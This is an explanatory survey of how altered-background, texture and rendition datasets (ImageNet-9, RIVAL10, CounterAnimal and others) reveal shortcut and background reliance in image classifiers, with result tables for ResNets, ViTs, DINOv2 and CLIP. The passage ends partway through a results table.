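# ImageNet-9, Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-R: what altered backgrounds, textures and renditions reveal about image classifiers

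## Background: how a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

Researchers use three collections of unusual images, ImageNet-9, Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-R, to find out what an image classifier bases its answers on. An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. It may name a cow correctly because of the cow or because of the meadow around it, and on ordinary photographs the answer is the same either way.

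### ImageNet and the models that learn from it

All three collections derive from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, and from the yearly competition that used part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the competition's dataset. They chose 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, with no class containing another. For each class they queried Flickr and other search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the object. A manual check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels. Since 2012 the dataset has held 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

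Nearly all of these images are photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) quotes the instruction that annotators received: "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A few classes, most obviously triceratops, still contain many depictions.

A classifier trained on ImageNet produces 1,000 scores for each image, one per class, which a standard formula converts into probabilities that add up to one. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which the labelled class gets the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share on which it gets one of the five highest. The organisers allowed five guesses because each image has only one label but may show several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, with nothing in the image to indicate which of the two the label names.

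The standard example of a classifier is ResNet-50, a convolutional network (CNN). A CNN is an image model that applies small filters at every position of the picture. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones, so they respond to wider and wider areas. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5 accuracy.

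A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) stress in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that each layer of a CNN is built to favor nearby pixels, while a ViT must learn almost all spatial relations from data. Trained on ImageNet alone, their models were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and they caught up only when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

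*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained CLIP on 400 million web images and their accompanying text to pick out which text belongs to which image. CLIP classifies a new picture by comparing it with the names of the classes and choosing the closest match. It equalled the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training images. CLIP is a training method, and its image encoder can be either a CNN or a ViT, so differences between "CLIP" and "CNNs" may reflect training data as much as architecture.

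### Shortcuts, and why ordinary tests miss them

A cue is any property of an image that a classifier may use, such as shape, texture, colour or background. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Testing on beach pictures is an example of a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on.

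Ordinary test accuracy cannot expose the problem because ImageNet's organisers collected the validation and test images with the same search strategy as the training images, and divided them at random. If 95% of the cow photographs in the training set show grass, about 95% of those in the test set do too, so a network that relies on grass scores about as well as one that recognises cows. It may even score better on images where the cow is small or half hidden. A larger test set collected the same way doesn't help, since it has the same proportion of cow photographs with grass.

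"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) describes a toy experiment in which researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched class. At least three rules fit the training images: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect shape to be the right rule, but nothing in the data marks it as such.

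Whether a reason counts as wrong therefore depends partly on what the classifier is for. A meadow is real evidence for a cow, and people also react faster to objects in their usual surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note in the same paper. They see the difference between people and classifiers as one of degree, since human answers suffer much less when the context is missing.

Training pushes models towards such cues because the usual objective is only to reduce errors, and it doesn't restrict which cues a model uses to do so. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a paper on traces of the camera in image models, gives an example from ImageNet, the graffiti that often covers the sides of freight cars. It also cites earlier work in which networks relied on a simple, misleading cue because the more informative cue available was harder to learn.

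### Sufficiency, preference and reliance

The claim that a model "uses" the background or texture can mean several things, and much of the later argument about texture comes from confusing these meanings.

A cue is sufficient if a network can classify images with it when little else is left. In *Noise or Signal*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-9, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with the object removed. These networks reached around 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine classes. This is good evidence that backgrounds contain information about the class, but weaker evidence about ordinary models, which are trained with the object in view. The pretrained ImageNet networks they tested scored only 12 to 21% on one of the same background-only tests.

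A classifier's preference is the cue it follows when two cues disagree. The usual test uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A model's shape bias is the proportion of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. It doesn't measure how often the model recognises either one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model which names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same score as one which names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%.

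Reliance is how much accuracy falls when a cue is taken away:

reliance on a cue = accuracy on the original images − accuracy on the same images without the cue

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measure reliance on a cue by dividing the accuracy that remains without it by the original accuracy. They argue that preference is a poor guide to reliance. When cues conflict, a model may follow one because it is conspicuous, yet depend heavily on another that it rarely follows.

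Accuracy is a fairly blunt measure of how much a classifier relies on a cue, because it changes only when the answer changes. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) therefore measures a cue's effect as the predicted class's score on the full image minus the same class's score on a matched image without the cue. A cue can add a good deal to that score even when the rest of the picture is enough to produce the same answer. In such cases the model uses the cue, but removing it does not change accuracy.

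An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A classifier sorts photographs of ambulances and fire engines, in equal numbers, and has learned only two cues. One is the lettering on the side, which is legible in 40% of the photographs. The other is colour, since every ambulance is white and every fire engine is red. The classifier follows the lettering when it is legible and the colour otherwise, so it is always right on ordinary photographs. If neither cue is available, it guesses.

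| Cue | Accuracy with this cue alone | Conflicts it wins | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 70% | 100% | 0 points |
| Colour | 100% | 0% | 30 points |

The 70% comes from the 40% of photographs with legible lettering plus half of the other 60%, where the classifier guesses. A researcher who painted "AMBULANCE" on red fire engines would conclude that the classifier relies on lettering. One who blurred the lettering would find no change in accuracy, and one who removed the colour would find a loss of 30 points. All three measurements would be correct. Lettering is informative, and the classifier follows it whenever it conflicts with colour, but the classifier can do without lettering because it can always use colour instead.

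Real tests do not always fit only one of the three. The main measure on ImageNet-9, the background gap, is accuracy with backgrounds from the object's own class minus accuracy with backgrounds from random classes. Xiao and colleagues use it to measure reliance, here meaning dependence on the correct background. But a random background usually belongs to another class, so it can pull the model towards a wrong answer as well as remove a helpful cue. The gap therefore also reflects some preference.

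### BagNets: classification from small patches

Some of the earliest strong evidence that ImageNet leaves room for shortcuts came from a network that cannot see whole objects. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, started from ResNet-50 and replaced many of its filters of 3 by 3 pixels with filters of 1 by 1, which do not widen the view from one layer to the next. In the resulting BagNets, each of the final features depends on a square patch of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, out of an image of 224 by 224. The network computes from each patch its evidence for every class, and averages over all *N* patches:

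score of class *c* = (1/*N*) × (evidence for *c* in patch 1 + … + evidence for *c* in patch *N*)

A sum is the same in any order, so the layout of the patches doesn't affect the answer. Brendel and Bethge's example is a picture of five loose wheels, which would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

The BagNet with 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the image's area, reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. With 17-pixel patches, about 0.6% of the area, it reached 80.5%, the level of AlexNet, the CNN whose success in the 2012 competition turned the field to deep networks. When Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets for their 2018 paper on texture, they got 86.4% and 80.3% for these two sizes and 70.0% for 9-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. Top-5 accuracy somewhat overstates how well small patches identify an object, because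 a bit of fur that narrows the answer to a few breeds of dog may be enough to count as correct. Even so, seeing the whole object added only about six points to the accuracy reached with 33-pixel patches.

A BagNet adds up the evidence from small patches, so researchers can identify which patches contributed most. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch a tench like to hold it up for the camera. They recognised grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck, and book jackets by their print, which led to confusion with T-shirts. Other influential patches showed parts of the object itself, such as the eyes and legs of animals or the beaks of flamingos. In a picture of a deer, the forest behind it contributed little. Small patches thus contain bits of surroundings, surface texture and the contours of small parts.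 A BagNet's accuracy does not show how much each of these contributes, so high accuracy from small patches does not establish high accuracy from texture.

The BagNet result also shows only that small patches can be enough, not that ordinary networks rely on them. Brendel and Bethge tested whether they do, with mixed results. They scrambled images with an algorithm that keeps local statistics but destroys the overall arrangement. People found many of the scrambled images very hard, but the accuracy of VGG-16, an older CNN, dropped only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The algorithm does not work for ResNets, so for ResNet-50 they instead hid the hundred small squares, about an eighth of the picture, that a BagNet with 17-pixel patches rated most important. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to its leading class fell to 0.26. The best of four standard methods for finding important pixels, all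 with full access to ResNet-50, lowered it only to 0.38. ResNet-50 evidently uses many of the same patches as the BagNet. But the deeper networks also combined information from distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did, which a BagNet cannot do, and Brendel and Bethge claimed only that many networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part".

Learning more about full-sized networks requires images in which one cue changes and the others stay the same, as far as possible. ImageNet-9 changes the background and leaves the object as it was. Stylized-ImageNet gives each photograph the colours and textures of a randomly chosen painting but mostly keeps the object's overall shape. ImageNet-R keeps only the object's class, replacing the photograph with a drawing, toy, sculpture or other rendition in which texture, outline and background may all differ at once.

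## ImageNet-9: swapping the background behind the object

ImageNet-9 consists of ImageNet photographs in eight versions. Some keep the object and its background together, some remove one of the two, and some put the object in front of a background from another picture. Xiao and colleagues built it to measure how the background affects a network's answer while the object is still visible. The closest earlier work, *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016), could not measure this because it showed only one part at a time. Zhu, Xie and Yuille trained some networks on the object regions of ImageNet images and others on the background regions. The networks did better than people when both saw only the background, but worse when both saw only the object.

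### From 1,000 classes to nine

The nine classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English nouns in a tree, with each breed of dog under "dog" and "dog" under "carnivore". ImageNet takes its classes from the same tree, so Xiao and colleagues could merge those that share an ancestor. They merged 370 of the 1,000 classes into dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore (without the dogs), insect, musical instrument, primate and fish. The merged classes range from 116 ImageNet classes for dog to 16 for fish.

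Xiao and colleagues needed broad classes because annotators had drawn bounding boxes, rectangles that show where an object is, on too few of ImageNet's images to fill all the original classes. For simplicity, they kept only images with exactly one box.

A box also contains some background in its corners, so they used GrabCut, an older algorithm that needs no training data, to find the object's outline. GrabCut treats everything outside the box as background, estimates which colours are typical of the object and the background, and redraws the border between the object and background several times. They dropped images on which GrabCut failed, and images that lost half or more of the box when cropped to the networks' input size. For the versions without an object, they also required that the box cover no more than 90% of the picture, because a larger box would leave almost no background.

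They then checked the test images by hand. They removed cut-outs that included a lot of background or missed the object. They also removed "background" images in which the object was still visible, for instance because annotators had boxed only one of two dogs. They did not check the training images this way, so networks trained on the altered versions learned from some badly cut pictures.

Each of the nine classes has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, after images were discarded at random to make the classes equal. With only 4,050 test images in all, sampling error alone can shift an accuracy near 80% by a little over a percentage point in either direction. A larger training set, IN-9L, contains all the images from the same 370 ImageNet classes, with or without bounding boxes, and is about four times as big.

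### The eight versions

| Version | Object | Background | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | How accurate is the model on ordinary photographs? |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged | Is the background enough to name the class? |
| Only-BG-T | rectangle filled with background | unchanged | Is it enough without a black rectangle in the picture? |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | What does the object's outline add? |
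| Only-FG | unchanged | black | Is the object enough? |
| Mixed-Same | cut out and pasted | from another image of the same class | What does pasting cost when the background still fits? |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out and pasted | from an image of a random class | How accurate is the model when the background carries no information? |
| Mixed-Next | cut out and pasted | from an image of the next class | What happens when the background always suggests the same wrong class? |

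Only-BG-T fills in the large black rectangle where the object had been, because such a rectangle is unusual in a photograph and a network may react to it. Xiao and colleagues found the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the picture that lay entirely outside the object's bounding box. They tiled a blank image with copies of that strip, then used the part at the object's position to fill the rectangle. The result looks crude, but everything in it comes from the original background.

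Xiao and colleagues avoided neural networks trained to fill holes in pictures, although these would have produced more natural results. Such networks have learned which objects belong in which places, so one filling a hole next to a flower might add an insect, restoring information that the experiment was meant to remove. They were also slow and inaccurate on large holes, which was a problem because many ImageNet objects fill much of the frame.

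The backgrounds in the three Mixed versions come from Only-BG-T. Xiao and colleagues explain in a blog post that, for Mixed-Next, they numbered the classes from 1 to 9 and gave each object a background from the next class, with class 9 objects getting backgrounds from class 1. If dogs are class 1 and birds class 2, every dog appears on a background from a bird image.

"Background" here means everything outside the object's outline, including the scene, its colours and textures, and any other objects in the picture. The dataset cannot be used to separate the effects of these. Xiao and colleagues briefly tried blurring the background instead of replacing it. Ordinary networks did better on those images than on objects against a black background, so a blurred background still contains some information about the class.

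### The background gap

In terms of these versions, the background gap (BG-gap) is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

The June 2020 preprint gives these results for ResNet-50, in percent. "Pretrained" means the network was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with no further training on the nine ImageNet-9 classes.

| Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
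|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, Original version | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 |
| IN-9L | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| All of ImageNet (pretrained) | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |

Among the networks Xiao and colleagues compared, the gap was 13 to 22 points for those trained on IN-9L and 6 to 14 points for pretrained ones.

Subtracting accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Mixed-Same isolates the effect of the background's class better than subtracting it from accuracy on Original. Cutting an object out leaves rough edges and often a thin rim of the old background. Both Mixed versions have these flaws, so their effects mostly cancel. The choice of baseline also changes how networks compare. Measured from Original, the IN-9L network would lose 20.7 points and the pretrained one 19.9, and the two would look about equally dependent on backgrounds.

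Object size also leaks information about the class, since a network can learn that some classes tend to fill more of the frame than others. To measure how much the hole in a background-only image reveals, Xiao and colleagues took a network trained on Only-FG, which shows objects against black, and tested it on images without objects. It scored about 23%, twice the rate of guessing. The pasted object has the same size in Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so this clue mostly cancels too. However, a pasted background still has a tiled area where its own object used to be, and in Mixed-Same that object belonged to the right class. A small part of the gap between the two datasets may therefore reflect size rather than scenery.

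The gap also slightly understates the difference between a background that fits and one that clashes. Mixed-Rand draws the background's class at random, so about one background in nine fits by luck:

accuracy on Mixed-Rand = 1/9 × accuracy with fitting backgrounds + 8/9 × accuracy with clashing ones

The difference in accuracy between fitting and clashing backgrounds is therefore 9/8 of the gap, which for the IN-9L network is 16.1 points instead of 14.3. The difference is similar on Mixed-Next, where no background fits. The same network scored 71.2% there, 18.7 points below its score on Mixed-Same.

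Only-FG, which shows objects against black, provides a baseline for estimating how much backgrounds help or mislead the network. The IN-9L network classified 84.1% of these images correctly. A fitting background raised accuracy by 5.8 points and a random one lowered it by 8.5, so misleading backgrounds accounted for more than half of the gap, and the loss of helpful ones for the rest. This split is approximate because a black background is itself unusual.

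ImageNet-9 keeps the object fixed while the background changes, so it is still useful for comparing single images as well as averages. *Inference Dynamics* pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that show the same object at the same position and size, and uses Only-FG as a stricter way of removing the background. *DECAF* (You, 2026), which presents a method for interpreting how models respond to altered inputs, uses the dataset for the same reason in an audit of 72 models.

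### How much a background can do

The networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone all did far better than chance. When each was tested on the kind of image it was trained on, the No-FG network scored highest, at 70.9%. No-FG images replace the object with a black silhouette, which still shows its outline. The same network scored only 48.9% on Original, no better than the network trained on Only-BG-T. It had evidently learned to use the silhouettes, which ordinary photographs don't contain.

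Networks trained on whole photographs can also use the object's outline, and they seem to do it better with more data. In the full results table, ResNet-50 trained on Original scored 42.2% on No-FG and 32.9% on Only-BG-B, a difference of 9 points. After training on IN-9L, the difference was 22 points. The preprint's text gives smaller differences, about 13 points for IN-9L and almost none for Original, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect is also not all due to shape, because a silhouette covers less of the picture than a rectangle and No-FG therefore leaves more of the background visible.

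Xiao and colleagues also estimated how often a network needs the background when it has the object as well. For each image, they used the network's prediction on Mixed-Rand to stand for the object alone and its prediction on Only-BG-T to stand for the background alone. They counted the background as necessary if the network was right on the full photograph and wrong on Mixed-Rand. For ResNet-50 trained on Original, the background was necessary in about 35% of the test images. In some of these the background alone was enough, and in others the network needed both parts. Natural backgrounds rarely caused errors. The network recognised the object in front of a random background but got the original photograph wrong in only about 3% of cases.

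The 35% is probably too high. An image counts towards it even if the network failed on Mixed-Rand because of a ragged cut-out or a misleading new background. The network lost 12 points of accuracy between Original and Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class, so part of the 35% must come from the pasting. The figure also comes from a network trained on only 45,000 images. That network's accuracy fell by 32.4 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, compared with 20.7 points for the network trained on the larger IN-9L set.

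Random backgrounds test the average case, so Xiao and colleagues tested the worst case by searching for a background that would make ResNet-50 predict the background's class instead of the object's. They found one for 87.5% of the objects. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, though most insect backgrounds did so far less often. For about two thirds of the non-insect objects, at least one insect background worked.

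A search of this kind finds rare failures, so its result depends on how many backgrounds it covers. If each background independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a given object to be misclassified, a search through 2,000 backgrounds would succeed for 86% of objects. Some objects are also easy to misclassify, since the IN-9L network got 16% of them wrong even on a black background. The 87.5% result is good evidence that a network will rarely classify an object correctly against every possible background. It is weak evidence of how often a network will go wrong in ordinary use, for which the 75.6% accuracy on Mixed-Rand is a better guide.

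Xiao and colleagues conclude that networks appear to depend on backgrounds more than people do. They base this on people's ability to recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures, but did not test people on the altered images. Like Geirhos and colleagues, they accept that using the background is often sensible, for instance when the object is blurred or half hidden.

### Training on random backgrounds

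If a network uses backgrounds because they predict the class in its training data, breaking that link should stop it. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and testing it on all the others. Some of the results, in percent:

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
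| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |
| Only-FG | 54.6 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 22.6 |

Training on Mixed-Rand instead of Original raised accuracy by about 18 points on Mixed-Rand and 22 points on Mixed-Next, and eliminated the background gap. The network trained on Mixed-Rand did only slightly better than chance on backgrounds alone, and its accuracy varied by less than four points across the five versions that contain the object. Maps of the pixels that most influenced its answers highlighted more of the object than the maps for the network trained on Original, at least in the examples that Xiao and colleagues show.

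Training on Mixed-Rand lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. The network trained on Mixed-Same, where objects are pasted onto fitting backgrounds, used the background about as much as the network trained on Original, yet it got only 75.0% on ordinary photographs. So about 11 of the 13 points lost seem to come from training on cut-and-pasted pictures, and only about 2 from the random backgrounds. Cleaner cut-outs, or a mixture of altered and ordinary images, might therefore preserve much of the benefit with a smaller loss of accuracy. Training on pasted images improved accuracy on Mixed-Rand only when the backgrounds were random, which suggests that the random backgrounds produced the gain.

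In Mixed-Next, the background is misleading by human standards but perfectly reliable in the training data. The network trained on it learned that a background of one class means an object of the class before it. It scored 78.1% on new Mixed-Next images, the highest score in that column, but only 52.3% on ordinary photographs, where that pattern doesn't hold, and below chance on backgrounds alone.

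Removing backgrounds from the training images does not have the same effect as randomising them. The network trained on Only-FG scored 84.2% on new objects against black backgrounds but 35.9% on Mixed-Rand. Because its training images had no backgrounds, it could not learn which part of a cluttered picture to ignore.

### Why pretrained networks have a smaller gap

Training on all of ImageNet reduced ResNet-50's gap to 6.0 points without any altered images, and Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why. They first suspected that 1,000 narrow classes force a network to rely on the object, because the background doesn't help distinguish, for example, two breeds of dog on the same lawn. To test this, they took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups, 144 in all, and trained networks on the same images with the classes merged to different degrees. The network trained on all 144 classes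 had a gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than that of the network trained on nine, and it was less accurate on Original.

They then varied the amount of training data from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. Accuracy rose on every test, and the gap stayed almost the same. But in their main results, ResNet-50's gap was 20.2 points after training on Original and 14.3 after training on the larger IN-9L. The experiment on dataset size used a lower learning rate than the main one, so the effect of more data remains unclear. Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it, did not help.

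Xiao and colleagues left the question open. They suggested that the gap might shrink with more images of the nine classes than ImageNet contains, or that images from its other classes might be responsible.

Another difficulty is that, by their figures, the pretrained network is hardly any better when the background is wrong. It scored 76.3% on Mixed-Rand and the IN-9L network scored 75.6%, a difference within sampling error. On Mixed-Same, the pretrained network scored 82.3% and the IN-9L network 89.9%. The pretrained network therefore has a smaller gap because it gains less from a pasted background that fits, not because it does better with one that clashes.

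One reason may be that Mixed-Same matches only the broad class. A penguin can be placed in a rainforest, because that still counts as a bird background. To a network trained on only nine classes, a rainforest may suggest "bird". For a network that learned penguins and parrots separately, the mismatch may make the image harder to classify. Such a network also has 630 classes outside ImageNet-9, and may label the image as something in the new scene, such as a fence or a lakeside, unless the scoring excludes those answers. If these explanations are right, part of the smaller gap comes from the test rather than from the network depending less on backgrounds.

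### More accurate networks and their backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues tested whether progress on ImageNet had come from better use of backgrounds, which would make newer networks easier to mislead. They plotted the ImageNet accuracy of many pretrained networks against their accuracy on each version of ImageNet-9. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on every version, including Only-BG-T, so they had become better at using backgrounds. But as ImageNet accuracy increased, accuracy on Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next rose faster than accuracy on backgrounds alone, and the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand narrowed.

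These two trends are compatible. As an invented example, suppose that networks add up evidence for each class and are shown a dog pasted into an underwater scene. An older network gets 2 units of evidence for "dog" from the animal and 1.5 for "fish" from the water, while a newer one gets 5 and 2. The newer network gets more evidence from the water, so it would do better on the background alone. It is also much harder to mislead, because "dog" leads by 3 units instead of 0.5.

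The trend was loose. Among the five pretrained networks for which Xiao and colleagues list exact figures, the compact MobileNet-v3 had the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 67.9%, and the largest gap, 13.6 points. The most accurate network, at 80.0%, had a gap of 7.8 points and scored higher than MobileNet-v3 on Only-BG-T, 20.6% against 15.7%. But ResNet-50 had the smallest gap with an ImageNet accuracy in the middle of the range, and EfficientNet-b0, which was nearly as accurate, had a gap twice as large.

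Xiao and colleagues took the narrowing gap as a sign that a network can become less sensitive to backgrounds without losing accuracy on ImageNet. They were less sure how to interpret the rising scores on backgrounds alone. Networks may need the background to reach their reported accuracy, or standard training may favour using it even where they could be as accurate without it. In the second case, Xiao and colleagues thought networks might keep relying on backgrounds until explicitly trained not to.

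How much more robust the better networks were depends on the measure. The gap between two accuracies tends to shrink as both approach 100%, whatever the cause, and the better networks look less robust when error rates are compared instead. Random backgrounds raised MobileNet-v3's error rate from 30.3% to 43.9%, a factor of 1.4, and that of the most accurate pretrained network from 14.6% to 22.4%, a factor of 1.5. Among networks trained on IN-9L, the factor was 1.9 for the weakest and 2.4 for ResNet-50. The better networks made fewer mistakes overall, including on random backgrounds, but random backgrounds multiplied their errors by at least as much as those of the weaker networks.

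## Background reliance in newer models and newer tests

Newer networks classify far more ImageNet-9 images correctly than networks from 2020 did, but they still lose accuracy when the background doesn't fit the object. In a 2026 comparison, all 35 models did worse as the objects became less typical of the scene. Some tests exaggerate the effect of the background because other factors, such as crude editing or unusually difficult photographs, also lower accuracy.

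ImageNet-9 is open to three objections. Its pasted objects look unnatural, so a network may fail because of the editing. Its nine broad classes are easy to tell apart, since a network can label an image "dog" without identifying the breed. Finally, a background is evidence about the object, and people use it too, so relying on it is not necessarily a fault. Later tests avoid one or more of these problems but usually introduce a new one.

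### Recent scores on ImageNet-9

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained on ImageNet's labels with DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. *LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) tested three image encoders trained on the same roughly 92 million web images and captions. One used CLIP's training method and another used SigLIP, a close variant. The third used LeVLJEPA, the paper's own method, which learns without comparing images to the wrong captions.

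| Model | Source | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | Xiao and colleagues | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet labels | Aniraj and colleagues | 97.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 4.7 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | Aniraj and colleagues | 98.1 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | Aniraj and colleagues | 98.3 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 5.3 |
| CLIP method, ViT-B | Kuhn and colleagues | 96.0 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 12.1 |
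| SigLIP, ViT-B | Kuhn and colleagues | 96.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA, ViT-B | Kuhn and colleagues | 97.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.3 |

(Accuracies in percent; the gaps come from unrounded figures.)

The larger DINOv2 model scored 14 points higher on Mixed-Rand than the 2020 ResNet-50. It improved almost as much on Mixed-Same, so the gap between its scores on the two tests is nearly the same as the ResNet-50's. Most of the improvement is therefore in recognising pasted objects on any background.

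The image-text encoders' gaps are about twice as large, but they are not comparable with the others because Kuhn and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each unchanged encoder, using ImageNet-9's ordinary photographs, in which the background predicts the broad class. Networks trained on the nine classes also had larger gaps in 2020. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to backgrounds, because it lost 17.2 points between Original and Mixed-Rand while SigLIP lost 18.1. But the two are level on the background gap, which cancels most effects of pasting.

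CLIP can also be tested without any training on the nine classes. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, report 91.9% accuracy on Mixed-Rand for ViT-L/14, a large CLIP model. They then used a segmentation model to cut out each object in a picture and gave CLIP each cut-out on a plain grey background. Accuracy rose to 95.2% when they used the true label to choose the cut-out, which gives CLIP unfair help, and fell to 88.6% when they chose without the label. Misleading backgrounds therefore probably lower this model's accuracy on ImageNet-9 by only about three percentage points.

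### Adding noise instead of pasting objects

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) left every object in its original place. Their dataset, RIVAL10, contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ship, bird and truck. Paid workers outlined the objects. The researchers then added random pixel noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths, and compared how much each harmed classification.

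Some models withstand noise of any kind better than others. To compare them, Moayeri and colleagues divided the difference between the two accuracies by the largest difference possible at that average accuracy:

relative foreground sensitivity = (accuracy with noisy background − accuracy with noisy object) / (2 × the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the mean of the two accuracies. A positive score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. A model that scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object has a sensitivity of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. One that scores 95% and 85% has a higher sensitivity, 0.5, although the difference is half as large, because the score is scaled by how far the accuracies could differ, and accuracies near 100% leave little room.

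On average, the models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores, which fits the 2020 finding that adversarial training did not shrink the background gap. CLIP and SimCLR, a method that trains without labels, also produced lower scores than ordinary training. Vision transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise increased, while ResNets hardly changed.

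Reliance on the background depended heavily on the object's class. For ships, noise in the background often did more damage than noise on the ship itself, and maps of influential pixels highlighted water and coastline. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found a similar pattern in 89 models by comparing each class's accuracy on images with the most and the fewest misleading cues. These gaps in accuracy had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Models with different designs tend to do poorly on the same classes, which suggests that much of the reliance comes from the data.

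RIVAL10 avoids the objection to pasting objects onto new backgrounds, but adding noise to only one part of a picture is hardly natural either. Its ten broad classes are also no harder to tell apart than the nine in ImageNet-9.

### Real animals in common and uncommon places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested CLIP models on unedited photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. They collected 300 to 800 pictures per animal from the wildlife-sightings website iNaturalist and sorted them by hand into backgrounds such as snow, grass and water. They then kept the 45 animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the pictures with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background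 in a hard group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's own | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
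| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a modern CNN | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

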